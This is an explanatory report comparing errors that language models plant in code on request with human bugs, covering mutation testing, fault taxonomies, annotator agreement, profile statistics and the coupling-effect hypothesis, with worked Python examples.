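# Do errors that language models inject into human-written code differ in kind from human bugs?

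## The question, and three meanings of "kind"

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. Since the 1970s, testers have also checked the tests themselves by deliberately putting small faults into a working program and seeing whether any test fails. This is called mutation testing. For most of its history, fixed rules produced the faults. A rule might replace a "less than or equal" sign with "less than" wherever one occurs. Large language models, the systems behind today's coding assistants, now produce faults too. A model receives working code and an instruction to plant an error, and returns a changed version that someone can give to a test suite, a repair tool or a reviewer.

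Errors that language models inject into human-written code are easy to produce, and whoever requests them has the original code to compare against. Bugs that people make by mistake are harder to collect, because someone has to find each one and work out what the correct code would have been. The injected errors are mostly of interest as substitutes for those bugs, which raises the question of whether the two differ in kind.

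### What planted errors are for

One use is to find gaps in a test suite, the tests that programmers run after each change. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Meta ran on 10,795 classes (units of code) from its Android apps. A model read each class, its existing tests and an example of a past privacy bug, and wrote a version containing a similar bug. The system kept the 9,095 versions that compiled and passed every existing test, so the tests had missed any bug they contained. It then discarded versions that seemed to behave exactly like the original, leaving 4,660. For each of these, the model tried to write a new test that would fail on the broken version and pass on the original, which produced 571 tests. Engineers at two trial events accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed.

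Researchers also use injected errors to train repair agents, programs in which a model searches a codebase, edits files and runs tests until a bug is gone. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had a single model break code and then repair it. The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. *SWE-growth* (2026) takes a similar approach and targets real issues kept out of training. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, produced 6,674 broken versions of 222 machine-learning projects to train and rank agents.

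Researchers also plant errors to test human and machine reviewers, whom they can score only if they know where the errors are. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then compared how many of the bugs people and models caught. The eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used planted faults with human reviewers, who read four short Python files.

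These uses don't all require injected bugs to resemble human bugs equally closely. Training exercises work if the agent gets better at real issues, as the agent of Wei and colleagues did, whether or not the bugs resemble human ones. Resemblance may still affect how many exercises the agent needs. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) got 2% better results with half as many training examples when they used bugs a model had introduced by accident while adding a feature than when they used bugs a model had planted deliberately.

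A reviewer's or test suite's score has no such outside check. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) holds that only artificial faults resembling real bugs give meaningful insight into what a test suite can detect. That seems too strong for a tester who only wants to find gaps, since an error unlike any real bug can still expose one. It is about right for anyone who uses the score to predict performance on real bugs, for example by assuming that a suite that catches 90% of planted errors would catch about 90% of real ones.

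A study of hardware design shows how far such a forecast can miss. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of circuit descriptions written in Verilog. On the same 42 designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 errors that code-writing models had made by accident (5.6%), but only 9 of 504 faults generated by a rule (1.8%). Testing on the rule-made faults alone would therefore have put the reviewers' miss rate at about a third of their rate on the models' accidental errors. The false-alarm rate on correct designs was nearly the same in both conditions (22% and 21%) because the correct code was the same. The comparison included neither human bugs nor errors injected by a model, so it doesn't directly measure how far apart those two are.

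McAleese and colleagues report a gap in the opposite direction, with planted bugs harder for people to catch than the model errors in their comparison set. That set, however, contained only errors that people had already caught once. Wu and colleagues found that the injected bugs rated most realistic were the hardest for machine repairers to fix. Even without planted errors, a benchmark's results depend on its sample. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best review agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that developers had found before merging a change into the main code, and 64.2% of those they found afterwards.

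### Faults, failures, oracles and mutants

Testers distinguish a fault, or bug, which is a defect in the code, from a failure, which is the wrong behaviour the defect causes when the program runs. Everyday speech uses "bug" for both. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, adds "error" between the two, meaning the part of the running system's state that has gone wrong and may or may not lead to a failure. Writers on language models mostly use "error" for the defect itself, so an "injected error" is a fault.

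A fault can sit in a program for years without any effect. Avižienis and colleagues call it dormant until it produces a wrong state, and active from then on. A test triggers a fault when the run reaches the faulty line, the state goes wrong there, and the wrong state changes the output. The test detects the fault only if its oracle, the part that decides whether the observed result is right, also reports the change as wrong. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to make that decision, as Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*.

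A mutant is a copy of a program with a small artificial fault in it, and a mutation operator is a fixed rule for making mutants. A test kills a mutant when it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. No test can kill an equivalent mutant, which *Mutation Analysis* (2022) defines as one that differs from the original in its text but has the same meaning. A surviving mutant may therefore be equivalent, or the tests may be weak, and telling which takes work. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) examined 65 model-written mutants that an extended set of tests had failed to detect, and judged only 9 to be equivalent and 49 to be serious bugs in edge cases. For example, in a task to count how often a substring occurs in a string, no test had tried an empty substring.

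### Four populations

Arguments about whether "AI bugs" differ from human ones tend to slide between several groups of faults. Four of them need separate names:

- Human bugs, which people make while trying to write correct code.
- Rule-made mutants, which a mutation operator produces mechanically.
- Injected errors, which a language model puts into existing code because someone asked it to.
- Accidental model errors, which a language model makes while trying to write or change code correctly.

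Evidence about one group is easily mistaken for evidence about another. The "real bugs" in Mahmud's main comparison are accidental model errors. *Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of accidental model errors when it calls model and human defects qualitatively distinct, but the model errors in its own dataset are injected. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues commissioned fit none of the four groups, because people planted them in model-written code.

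Faults can differ in who made them and in whether they were deliberate, and a comparison that changes both at once cannot show which mattered. Sonwane and colleagues varied only the intent. They asked the same agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, either to break a project or to add a feature to it, and in both cases kept the results that made existing tests fail.

### Three meanings of "kind"

"Differ in kind" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own evidence.

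A difference in kind may be a difference in class. A fault taxonomy sorts faults into classes such as wrong conditions, wrong data or wrong loops, and an injected error would differ in kind if it fitted none of the classes that human bugs fall into. The choice of taxonomy matters because some taxonomies consider intent. Avižienis and colleagues, for example, sort faults by, among other things, whether someone introduced them deliberately. Such a scheme separates injected errors from accidental ones by definition, even when the two are identical, so it cannot help answer the question.

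Injected errors may also differ from human bugs in form, that is, in whether a mutation operator could have made the edit to the program's text.

The remaining meaning is behaviour, where two faults are alike if the same tests expose both. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023) measures this with the Ochiai coefficient, which is the number of tests that fail on both faulty versions divided by the square root of the product of the numbers that fail on each. It is 1 when exactly the same tests fail on both, even if the two edits look nothing alike, and 0 when no test fails on both.

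This one number doesn't capture another aspect of behaviour, which is how often a wrong internal state disappears before it reaches the output. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) found that in unit tests this was rare among 386 real faults but substantial among mutants. The researchers still allow that tests which kill the mutants may be good at finding the real faults.

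Ratings of realism are a separate measure. A domain expert judged 27 of 30 bugs sampled from Wu and colleagues' collection to be plausible in production code. But a bug can look plausible to an expert and still belong to a class that people seldom produce, or fail tests that human bugs pass.

### One function, three faults

One example is a small Python function that counts the values between two bounds. Under its specification, the bounds count as inside, repeated values count each time, and the caller may give the bounds in either order.

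```python
def count_between(values, a, b):
    low, high = min(a, b), max(a, b)
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if low <= v <= high:
            count += 1
    return count
```

Here are three ways to get one line of it wrong:

```python
low, high = a, b         # human bug: reversed bounds not handled
if low < v <= high:      # rule-made mutant: <= became <
for v in set(values):    # injected error: duplicates silently dropped
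```

The human bug is an oversight by someone who didn't consider that a caller might pass 7 before 3. A mutation operator produced the mutant. The injected error uses a Python set, which keeps only one copy of each value, in a line that looks like harmless tidying. The labels are only for illustration, since a person could write `set(values)` and a model could forget about reversed bounds.

None of the three faults belongs to a new class. Granger and colleagues gave their models a taxonomy of five classes: input/output, variable/data, logic/condition, loop/iteration and function/procedure. The mutant is a logic/condition fault. The missing swap could go under input/output or logic/condition, and the dropped duplicates under variable/data or loop/iteration. Two people might well sort these faults differently, but neither would need a new class.

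The bugs differ in form. Replacing `<=` with `<` is a standard mutation operator. The human bug replaces two function calls with their own arguments. A rule could produce it if applied twice on the same line, but a rule that deleted the line would leave `low` undefined and crash the program. Rules that swap operators or delete statements cannot wrap a variable in `set()`. Someone could still write a rule that does, so whether a bug differs in form depends on which mutation operators are on the list.

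For behaviour, five tests are enough:

| Test | Call | Correct | Human bug | Rule-made mutant | Injected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `count_between([1, 5, 9], 3, 7)` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | `count_between([3, 5, 9], 3, 7)` | 2 | 2 | **1** | 2 |
| C | `count_between([5, 5, 9], 3, 7)` | 2 | 2 | 2 | **1** |
| D | `count_between([1, 5, 9], 7, 3)` | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| E | `count_between([3, 3, 5], 7, 3)` | 3 | **0** | **1** | **2** |

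If the suite holds tests A to D, each of the three faults makes a different test fail, so the Ochiai coefficient between any two of them is 0 and they look like three different kinds of fault. Adding test E gives each fault two failing tests, one of which it shares with the others, and the coefficient for every pair rises to 0.5. With only A and E in the suite, the coefficient is 1 and the faults are indistinguishable, although the code has not changed. Whether injected errors are found to behave like human bugs therefore depends partly on the tests, and a coarse suite will make almost any two faults look alike.

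The oracle and the specification also matter. An oracle that checked only that the answer was a whole number between zero and the length of the list would accept every wrong answer in the table, so the tests would trigger the faults but detect none of them. If the specification required callers to give the lower bound first, the missing swap would not be a fault.

### Proportions

Much of the evidence on planted errors consists of percentages, and a difference in percentages does not by itself show a difference in kind. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) injected faults into OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, using a rule-based tool and two language models trained on real Python bugs. On 37 functions that all three altered, the tool's faults caused an observable failure in 19 cases and the models' faults in 18 and 22.

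However, the mix of failure types differed. Among the 20 of these functions that belong to Nova, the component that manages virtual machines, the rule-made faults crashed a service at start-up once, while the two models' faults did so six and five times. The rule-made faults caused seven silent failures, in which an operation reports success but leaves something unusable behind, while the models' faults caused two and four. Both methods produced both types of failure, but in different proportions, which matters to anyone estimating how often a cloud service will fail silently.

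A difference in kind would require a class, form or behaviour that occurs in one population and practically never in the other. Such a difference is hard to establish from small samples, even when they seem to show one. In Cinder, the storage component of OpenStack, one of the models' faults failed silently and none of the 20 rule-made faults did. But rules can produce silent failures, since 7 of 23 rule-made faults failed silently in the full set of Nova runs.

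## Sorting bugs with a fault taxonomy

A fault taxonomy lets researchers compare injected errors with human bugs by counting. They take a sample of each, assign every fault to a class and compare the counts for each class. The result depends on how the classes are defined and how consistently people apply them.

### Classifying a fault by its fix

Many studies of bugs borrow a scheme from IBM. Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) designed it in *Orthogonal Defect Classification* to show a development team which stage of its work was going wrong while there was still time to act. They asked programmers what they had changed to correct each defect, because the programmers had just made the change and could report it accurately. The researchers thought that asking where each defect came from would produce little more than opinions.

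In Orthogonal Defect Classification, or ODC, the fix therefore decides the class. The 1992 version has eight defect types, and within each the programmer notes whether something was missing or incorrect:

- Assignment: a few lines set a value wrongly or not at all, for example when a variable starts with the wrong value.
- Checking: the program fails to validate data properly before using it.
- Algorithm: the programmer has to rewrite a procedure or a local data structure, but the design can stay as it is.
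- Interface: components pass each other the wrong information, for example through a parameter list.
- Timing/serialization: parts of the program mismanage a resource that they share.
- Function: a substantial capability is missing or wrong, and the repair needs a formal design change.
- Build/package/merge: the mistake lies in version control or in assembling the product.
- Documentation: the mistake lies in publications or maintenance notes.

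The two bugs in `count_between`, the function from the previous section that counts the values between two bounds given in either order, fall into different classes. The rule-made mutant had `<` where `<=` belonged. The fix restores the operator in a condition, so the fault is incorrect checking. The injected error wrapped the list in `set()`. The fix removes that extra step, so the fault is an algorithm fault.

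The human bug is harder to classify. Its author assigned `a` and `b` to `low` and `high` and forgot that the bounds might arrive reversed. A developer could fix this by assigning `min(a, b)` and `max(a, b)` instead, which corrects an assignment, or by adding a line that swaps the bounds when the first is larger, which supplies a missing piece of the algorithm. The same bug can therefore be classified in two ways, depending on the fix.

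The fix for an injected error is the code the model started from, but the fix for a human bug is whatever repair a maintainer chose, which can be larger or smaller than the original mistake. Some of the difference in how the two kinds of bugs are distributed across classes may therefore reflect how people repair code.

ODC also records a "trigger", the circumstance that exposed the defect, such as heavy load or recovery from a crash. (This is different from a test triggering a fault.) Injected errors were not discovered this way, so only the defect type is useful for comparing them with human bugs.

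### Sorting by place, by cause and by construct

Boris Beizer's textbook *Software Testing Techniques* (1990) sorts bugs by whether they belong to the requirements, the features, the program's structure, its data, the coding, the integration of components, the system's architecture or the tests themselves. Each bug gets a four-digit number. Each further digit narrows the class, so a tester who knows little about a bug can stop after the first. Under the 2009 revision of the IEEE 1044 standard, testers fill in separate fields for each defect, including its type (such as data, interface or logic), whether something was wrong, missing or extra, its severity, and the activity during which it entered the product.

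A more recent scheme sorts bugs by cause. Catolino, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Not all bugs are the same*, read 1,280 bug reports from 119 projects in the Mozilla, Apache and Eclipse families and identified nine root causes, including configuration, network and performance problems. The scheme suits their aim, which was to help developers tell from a report what kind of problem they faced before anyone had fixed it. It is awkward for injected errors, though, because they have no bug report. Someone would first have to write one, and the wording would affect how the error was classified.

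Durães and Madeira (2006), in *Emulation of Software Faults*, had a purpose much closer to this report's. They wanted to insert realistic faults into programs automatically, to test how well systems withstood them. ODC's classes were too broad for that, because a class like "algorithm fault" doesn't specify what code to change. They therefore recorded which programming construct (a statement, an expression, a function call) each fault involved, and whether it was missing, wrong or extraneous. They then described the surrounding code in enough detail for a tool to find similar places. The resulting types include "missing function call" and "missing `if` construct plus statements".

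### What human bugs look like

*Field Studies on Resilience*, by Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, reports that field study, which examined patches for 668 faults in twelve open-source programs, including the text editor Vim and the Linux kernel. All the faults had escaped testing and were found after release. The researchers excluded timing faults because the patches contained no information about them, and compared the rest with the faults that Christmansson and Chillarege (1996) had studied in a large IBM operating system.

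| ODC type | Twelve open-source programs (668 faults) | IBM operating system | Vim alone (249) | Joe alone (78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 21.4% | 22.0% | 21.3% | 25.6% |
| Checking | 25.0% | 17.5% | 22.5% | 44.9% |
| Interface | 7.3% | 8.2% | 6.4% | 14.1% |
| Algorithm | 40.1% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 15.4% |
| Function | 6.1% | 8.7% | 5.2% | 0% |

Duraes and colleagues took the similarity between the first two columns as evidence that the mix of faults depends little on the program. The figures for individual programs support this less well. Joe and Vim are both text editors, but checking faults were twice as common in Joe as in Vim, and algorithm faults were a third as common. Duraes and colleagues treat Joe as the only exception, but checking faults also made up 38% of the 60 faults in MinGW, a set of programming tools, and only 8% of the 74 in ScummVM, which runs old adventure games.

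The study also found that most faults were omissions. A construct was missing in 429 of the 668 faults (64.2%), wrong in 221 (33.1%), and unnecessary in 18 (2.7%). The most common algorithm faults were a missing `if` together with the statements it governs (80 cases) and a missing function call (71). Another frequent type is a condition that lacks one of its parts. In Vim, for example, a line reported an error whenever a name was empty, but it should also have checked that the program was not skipping that command. Twelve such types accounted for about half of all the faults. Among interface faults, however, wrong constructs (38) outnumbered missing ones (11).

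Omissions are also prominent in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs that researchers use to evaluate repair tools. In *Dissection of a Bug Dataset*, Sobreira, Durieux and colleagues (2018) examined the patches for all 395 bugs then in the collection, which came from six projects. The median patch touched four lines, and 92% of the patches changed a single file. The most common repairs were adding a method call (243 patches), a conditional branch (206) and an assignment (136), and 77% of patches included at least one of the three. Nine patches (2.3%) only deleted lines, which is close to the share of extraneous constructs in the field study.

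Only 118 of the Defects4J patches (30%) consisted purely of added lines, whereas missing constructs made up 64% of the faults in the field study. These figures do not contradict each other, because the two studies counted different things. Adding the forgotten half of a condition changes an existing line, so it counts as a modification when patches are classified by line, but as a missing construct in Durães and Madeira's scheme.

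The largest collections of human bugs come from automatic searches and contain only small bugs. Karampatsis and Sutton (2019), in *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?*, searched the histories of 1,000 popular Java projects for changes that altered single statements and had a word such as "fix" or "bug" in their description. They found 153,652 such changes and matched them against 16 templates. The most common template, at 14.8% of all the changes, was a wrong identifier, where the programmer named one variable but meant another. Calls to the wrong function followed at 6.6%, then wrong numbers at 3.6%. Wrong binary operators, such as `<` in place of `<=`, made up 1.5%.

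Omissions are scarcer in this collection than in the field study, partly because of how Karampatsis and Sutton searched for bugs. They counted an `if` condition as one statement and each line under it as another, so a missing `if` with its contents spanned too many statements to be included. The other collections are selective too. Every Defects4J bug has a test that exposes it, and the field study includes only faults that testing had missed. A comparison between injected errors and "human bugs" therefore covers only the human bugs that met one of these selection criteria.

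### How far annotators agree

All these class shares rest on someone's judgement or on a program that imitates it. To measure how far two people agree, researchers commonly use Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement they would reach by luck:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of faults that both annotators put in the same class, and P_e is the share they would be expected to agree on if each assigned classes at random in their usual proportions. If two annotators agree on 75% of faults and would agree on 30% by chance, kappa is 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

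El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, computed kappa for an adapted version of ODC at a German company, where pairs of inspectors read code and classified the defects independently before they met. One pair reached 0.66 on the 99 defects that both inspectors had found, and the other reached 0.82 on 41. By the usual conventions, values above 0.6 are good and those above 0.75 are excellent. The first pair had trouble telling the "data" and "assignment" classes apart, and merging them raised that pair's kappa to 0.73.

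These figures probably overstate how well the scheme sorts faults in program logic. Almost half of the defects in the larger set concerned documentation, a class that is easy to recognise. The project had also dropped the algorithm class, the largest group in the field study, because a purchased library handled most of the algorithmic work.

Students found the algorithm class difficult to use. In *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, Falessi and Cantone gave 112 second-year students six hours of training and then 24 short pieces of Java and C++ to classify, each with one planted defect and its fix. On average, 69% of the students' answers matched the class chosen most often for that defect. The share was 83% when that class was checking, 54% when it was interface and 48% when it was algorithm. Overall, two students had a 43% chance of classifying the same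 defect differently.

Training lowered that chance from about 60% for defects unlike any in the lessons to 17% for defects of which the students had seen at least two examples. Falessi and Cantone expect experienced professionals to agree almost completely, although they did not test any. Their students worked on fragments of under twenty lines with the correction shown, which is easier than reading a patch to a real system.

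When students most often classified a defect as checking, most of the other answers were algorithm. They also mixed up assignment, algorithm and interface. A missing `if` can fit both checking and algorithm because it is a check and also a step of the procedure. By convention, Durães and Madeira count it as checking if the statements it should surround are present, and as algorithm if those statements are missing too. Another team could reasonably choose a different convention, and its checking and algorithm shares would then not be comparable with theirs.

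If annotators make the same mistakes on human and injected faults, the two profiles look more alike than they are. If they treat the two groups differently, they can create a difference where none exists. This can happen when one team classifies the injected faults and takes the human figures from an older study, or when annotators know which faults a model planted and expect those to be odd. Mixing the two samples and hiding their origin guards against this unequal treatment. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, settled disputes by discussion when they mapped the warnings of code-checking tools to ODC types. This method produces one agreed list but does not show how much the annotators differed at the start.

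### Why almost everything fits

ODC's designers meant it to have a category for every bug. Even if careful annotators classified a thousand injected errors and every one fit, that wouldn't show that language models make the same kinds of errors as people.

Chillarege and colleagues formally required the classes to form a "spanning set", so that any defect in the space they describe would fit into one. An early trial used five types. The number grew to eight in production because large projects had merging and concurrency problems that the trial had not contained. Beizer's taxonomy and IEEE 1044 each include an "other" class for defects that fit nowhere else.

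Every fault fits the division into missing, wrong and extraneous constructs, because adding, changing or removing code can correct any faulty program. Even deleting characters at random would produce faults that fit the scheme, at least when the program still ran.

A scheme fits the bugs it was derived from partly because researchers built it around them. The nine repair patterns of Sobreira and colleagues cover 373 of the 395 Defects4J patches (94%), but the researchers found the patterns by reading those same patches, merging and discarding candidates as they went. A fair test would measure the share of patches from another collection that the patterns cover.

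The fact that a model's bug fits a class in ODC is evidence that it resembles human bugs only to the extent that bugs unlike human ones would not fit. If 100% of humanlike bugs and 99% of very different ones fit some ODC class, then fitting one is almost no evidence that a bug is humanlike.

Narrower schemes leave out some faults, including human ones. Only 33% of the one-statement fixes that Karampatsis and Sutton collected matched any of their 16 templates, so failing to match a template would not distinguish an injected error from most of those human bugs. *TSSB-3M* (Richter, 2022) reports a similar result for Python, where about 43% of more than three million bugs fixed by changing one statement matched one of 20 patterns.

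In Richter's data, the number of bugs that match no pattern also depends on how finely the bugs are sorted. Many fixes that matched no pattern used the same basic edits to the program's structure as fixes that did, such as inserting an operator into an assignment. Counting those as matches raised the matching share to 72%. Most of the rest were partly related to a pattern, and only about 2% of all the bugs had nothing in common with any. Many of that 2% were mundane mistakes involving peculiarities of Python, such as forgetting to list `self`, the parameter through which a method refers to its own object.

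Injected errors can thus differ from human bugs mainly in how often each class occurs. Fine classes are more informative than broad ones, because a model might match the human rate of algorithm faults but hardly ever omit a function call, which is one type of algorithm fault. But fine classes are harder to use, because annotators have more boundaries to disagree about, and a sample of a hundred faults split among dozens of types leaves many types with one fault or none.

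### Comparing two profiles

An invented example shows what the usual statistics can establish. An annotator has classified 100 human faults and 100 injected errors into four ODC types:

| Type | Human | Injected | Expected in each if the profiles were the same | Contribution to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Checking | 30 | 45 | 37.5 | 3.00 |
| Algorithm | 40 | 30 | 35 | 1.43 |
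| Interface | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 1.67 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6.10 |

The chi-square test assumes that both samples come from populations with the same profile. The best estimate of that profile is the average of the two columns, which gives the expected count for each cell. The test statistic is the sum, over all cells, of the squared difference between the observed and expected counts divided by the expected count. For example, checking contributes 7.5² / 37.5 = 1.5 for each sample, or 3.0 together. The total is about 6.1. With four classes and two samples, there are 3 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.11. If the two populations had the same profile, samples of this size would differ at least this much about 11% of the time.

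The difference is not significant at the customary 0.05 threshold, but the profiles may still differ. If the true profiles were those in the table, a test with 100 faults in each group would miss the difference nearly half the time.

Total variation distance measures how big the difference is. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class shares:

½ × (|0.20 − 0.20| + |0.30 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.30| + |0.10 − 0.05|) = 0.15

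The distance runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with no class in common. Here, 15 of every 100 injected errors would have to move to another class for the profiles to match.

Now suppose the annotator had classified 1,000 faults of each sort and found the same percentages. The distance would still be 0.15, but chi-square would be ten times as large, about 61, and the p-value would be below one in a trillion. Chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the difference. In a very large sample, even a difference too slight to matter in practice can produce a very small p-value.

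Chance alone makes the distance between two samples greater than zero, even when both come from the same population. If that population had roughly this profile, two samples of 100 would lie about 0.09 apart on average, and two samples of 1,000 about 0.03. An observed distance of 0.15 is therefore much stronger evidence of a real difference with samples of 1,000 than with samples of 100. The chi-square test also assumes that the faults are independent. If a model inserted the 1,000 errors into only fifty functions, many of the errors will resemble each other, and the test will overstate the evidence.

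Neither number accounts for classification mistakes. El Emam and Wieczorek warn that chi-square can give quite misleading results when the class labels are unreliable. In the example, most of the gap is between checking and algorithm faults, which Falessi and Cantone's students often confused. If the annotator had mislabeled ten borderline algorithm faults in the injected sample as checking, correcting them would reduce the distance from 0.15 to 0.05.

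All four types occur in both columns, so the example shows at most a difference in proportions. Even a type found only among the injected errors would prove little here, because a type that makes up 3% of human bugs will be missing from about one in twenty samples of 100 human bugs.

Whether 0.15 is a large distance depends on how far human samples are from each other. The twelve open-source programs and the IBM operating system are 0.075 apart, half the distance in the example. Vim and Joe, two text editors written by people, are 0.34 apart, and chance would account for only about 0.09 of that at those sample sizes. Richter also found that the patterns had a similar frequency ranking in different collections of Python bugs, with rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.94, but that their shares differed. Wrong operands, for example, made up 12% of the bugs that matched a pattern in one collection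 and 6% in another. An injected profile that is 0.15 from one human sample may therefore be no further from it than the human bugs in another project are.

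## What mutation operators can express, and the two hypotheses behind them

Injected errors could belong to the same classes as human bugs and still differ from them in form. Whether they do depends on which edits mutation operators can make. Mutation testing also relies on an argument from the 1970s that tests that catch tiny faults should catch larger ones too. Anyone who replaces rule-made mutants with injected errors relies on the same argument, although its inventors had human programmers in mind.

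### From operators to a score

Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, describe the usual procedure. The tester runs the tests on the original program, fixes whatever fails, and chooses a set of operators. A tool applies each operator wherever it fits, making one change per copy, and runs the tests on every copy. The tester then looks for equivalent mutants among the survivors and leaves them out of the mutation score:

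mutation score = killed mutants / non-equivalent mutants

The table below shows one or two mutants of `count_between` from each common family of mutation operators. Tests A to D are from the first section. A is an ordinary case, B has a value on the lower bound, C has a repeated value, and D gives the bounds in reverse order. In Python, `low <= v <= high` is short for `low <= v and v <= high`.

| Operator family | Original code | Mutant | Tests that kill it |
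|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | `low <= v` | `low < v` | B |
| Relational | `v <= high` | `v < high` | none |
| Arithmetic | `count += 1` | `count -= 1` | A, B, C, D |
| Logical | `low <= v and v <= high` | `low <= v or v <= high` | A, B, C, D |
| Constant | `count = 0` | `count = 1` | A, B, C, D |
| Statement deletion | `count += 1` | `pass` | A, B, C, D |
| Absolute value | `return count` | `return abs(count)` | none |

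Two mutants survive. The one with `abs(count)` is equivalent to the original because the count is never negative. The one with `v < high` survives because no test has a value on the upper bound. Excluding the equivalent mutant, the score is 5 out of 6, or 83%. A new test F, `count_between([5, 7, 9], 3, 7)`, returns 2 on the original and 1 on the `v < high` mutant, which raises the score to 100%.

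Mutation tools offer different operators. PIT, a widely used tool for Java, edits compiled code. By default it shifts the boundaries of comparisons, negates conditions, swaps arithmetic operators, turns increments into decrements, removes minus signs, deletes calls to methods that return nothing, and replaces returned values with fixed ones such as zero or null. Major, which works inside the Java compiler, replaces arithmetic, relational, logical and shift operators, changes constants, and deletes statements. Neither tool replaces one variable with another by default.

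That omission matters for any comparison of form because a wrong identifier was the most common template among the one-statement fixes that Karampatsis and Sutton collected. Older tools did make such mutants. Mothra, a system for Fortran programs, had 22 operators, and two of them, which replaced a simple variable with another one or with an array element, produced 30 to 40% of all mutants. Jia and Harman report that when researchers left those two out, tests that killed the remaining mutants still killed 99.99% of the full set on average. In a later experiment with only five operators (relational, arithmetic, logical, absolute value, and the insertion of a unary operator such as a minus sign), the figure was still 99.5%.

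Researchers dropped variable replacement because it added little to the mutation score, regardless of how often programmers confuse variables. So an injected error that the mutation tool PIT cannot produce may still be a typical human mistake.

Mutation operators can imitate omissions, which made up most of the faults in the field study by Durães and Madeira. An operator starts from correct code, so deleting a function call produces the same text as forgetting to write it. Standard operators are less able to produce faults that need new code, such as the call to `set()` that drops repeated values in the first section's example.

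Studies also differ in what they count as a kill. Strong mutation, the usual form, requires the program's output to change. Weak mutation requires only that the internal state differ right after the changed code runs. This takes less computation, but it also credits tests for triggering wrong states that disappear before they reach the output.

### Equivalent mutants

No tool can find every equivalent mutant, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same on all inputs. Jia and Harman cite estimates that 10 to 40% of mutants are equivalent, and *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 4 to 39%. The share depends on which operators are used. Bybro (2003) found in *A Mutation Testing Tool for Java Programs* that 8% of mutants were equivalent and that half of these came from inserting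 absolute values.

Misjudging whether a mutant is equivalent can raise or lower the score. In the table, counting the equivalent mutant `abs(count)` would lower the score from 83% to 71%, and excluding `v < high` as equivalent would raise it to 100% and hide the gap in the tests.

Some tools detect equivalent mutants by looking for a contradiction. Suppose a line runs only when `x > 0`, and a mutant replaces `x` on that line with `abs(x)`. The mutant can behave differently only if `x` is positive and differs from its absolute value. No such number exists, so the mutant is equivalent. A tool based on this idea found about 48% of the equivalent mutants in eleven programs. Shu and colleagues tested language models on 3,302 Java mutants and 1,088 C mutants, each paired with its original. The models were more accurate than the older methods, but models that were only prompted did worse than models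 given extra training on the task.

The same difficulty arises with injected errors. A model may return a change labelled as a bug that never affects the result, and such a change should not count against the tests or a reviewer. Whether a change counts as equivalent also depends on what the tests compare. Jia and Harman mention mutants that give the right output but use more time or memory. A score based on output alone will treat an injected performance bug of this sort as no bug.

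### The case for testing with small faults

The number of possible faults in a program is enormous, and mutation operators make only the smallest. In *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward gave two reasons why this might be enough. The competent-programmer hypothesis is that programmers write code that is correct or only a few small changes from correct. The coupling effect is that tests that catch all simple faults are sensitive enough to also catch more complex ones. They regarded the coupling effect as an empirical principle and saw no hope of proving it.

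Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, set out how the two fit together. Let P be the program under test, and let Φ be the set of all programs close to P. Suppose a tester has found tests that meet two conditions:

- P gives the right answer on every test.
- Every program in Φ either behaves exactly like P or gives a different answer from P on at least one test.

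By the competent-programmer hypothesis, either P is correct or some program Q in Φ is. Suppose P is wrong. Then Q is correct and behaves differently from P on some input, so by the second condition the two programs give different answers on at least one test. But both give the right answer on every test. This is a contradiction, so P must be correct.

This proof is valid but useless in practice, because Φ is far too large to check. The coupling effect is the hypothesis that tests that distinguish P from a small set of mutants, each one simple change away from P, also distinguish it from everything else in Φ. If it holds, the tester only has to check the mutants.

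In one example from Budd and colleagues, killing a mutant leads a tester to a fault already in the program. A Fortran routine for tabulating data takes an array of three numbers: a lower limit, a number of intervals and an upper limit. In the faulty version, one line reads the upper limit where it should read the number of intervals. One mutant changes a different line, so that the program compares a data value with 1 instead of with a variable that holds the upper limit at that point. To kill this mutant, the tester needs a data value below 1 but above the upper limit, so the upper limit must also be below 1. The faulty line then sets the number of intervals to zero or less, and the program tries to use an array element that does not exist, which exposes the fault.

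Budd and colleagues also show the coupling effect failing. Their example uses decision tables, but it is easier to follow as code. A program asks four yes/no questions and acts if the first and third answers match:

```python
act = (q1 == q3)   # original
act = (q2 == q3)   # one change
act = (q1 == q4)   # one change
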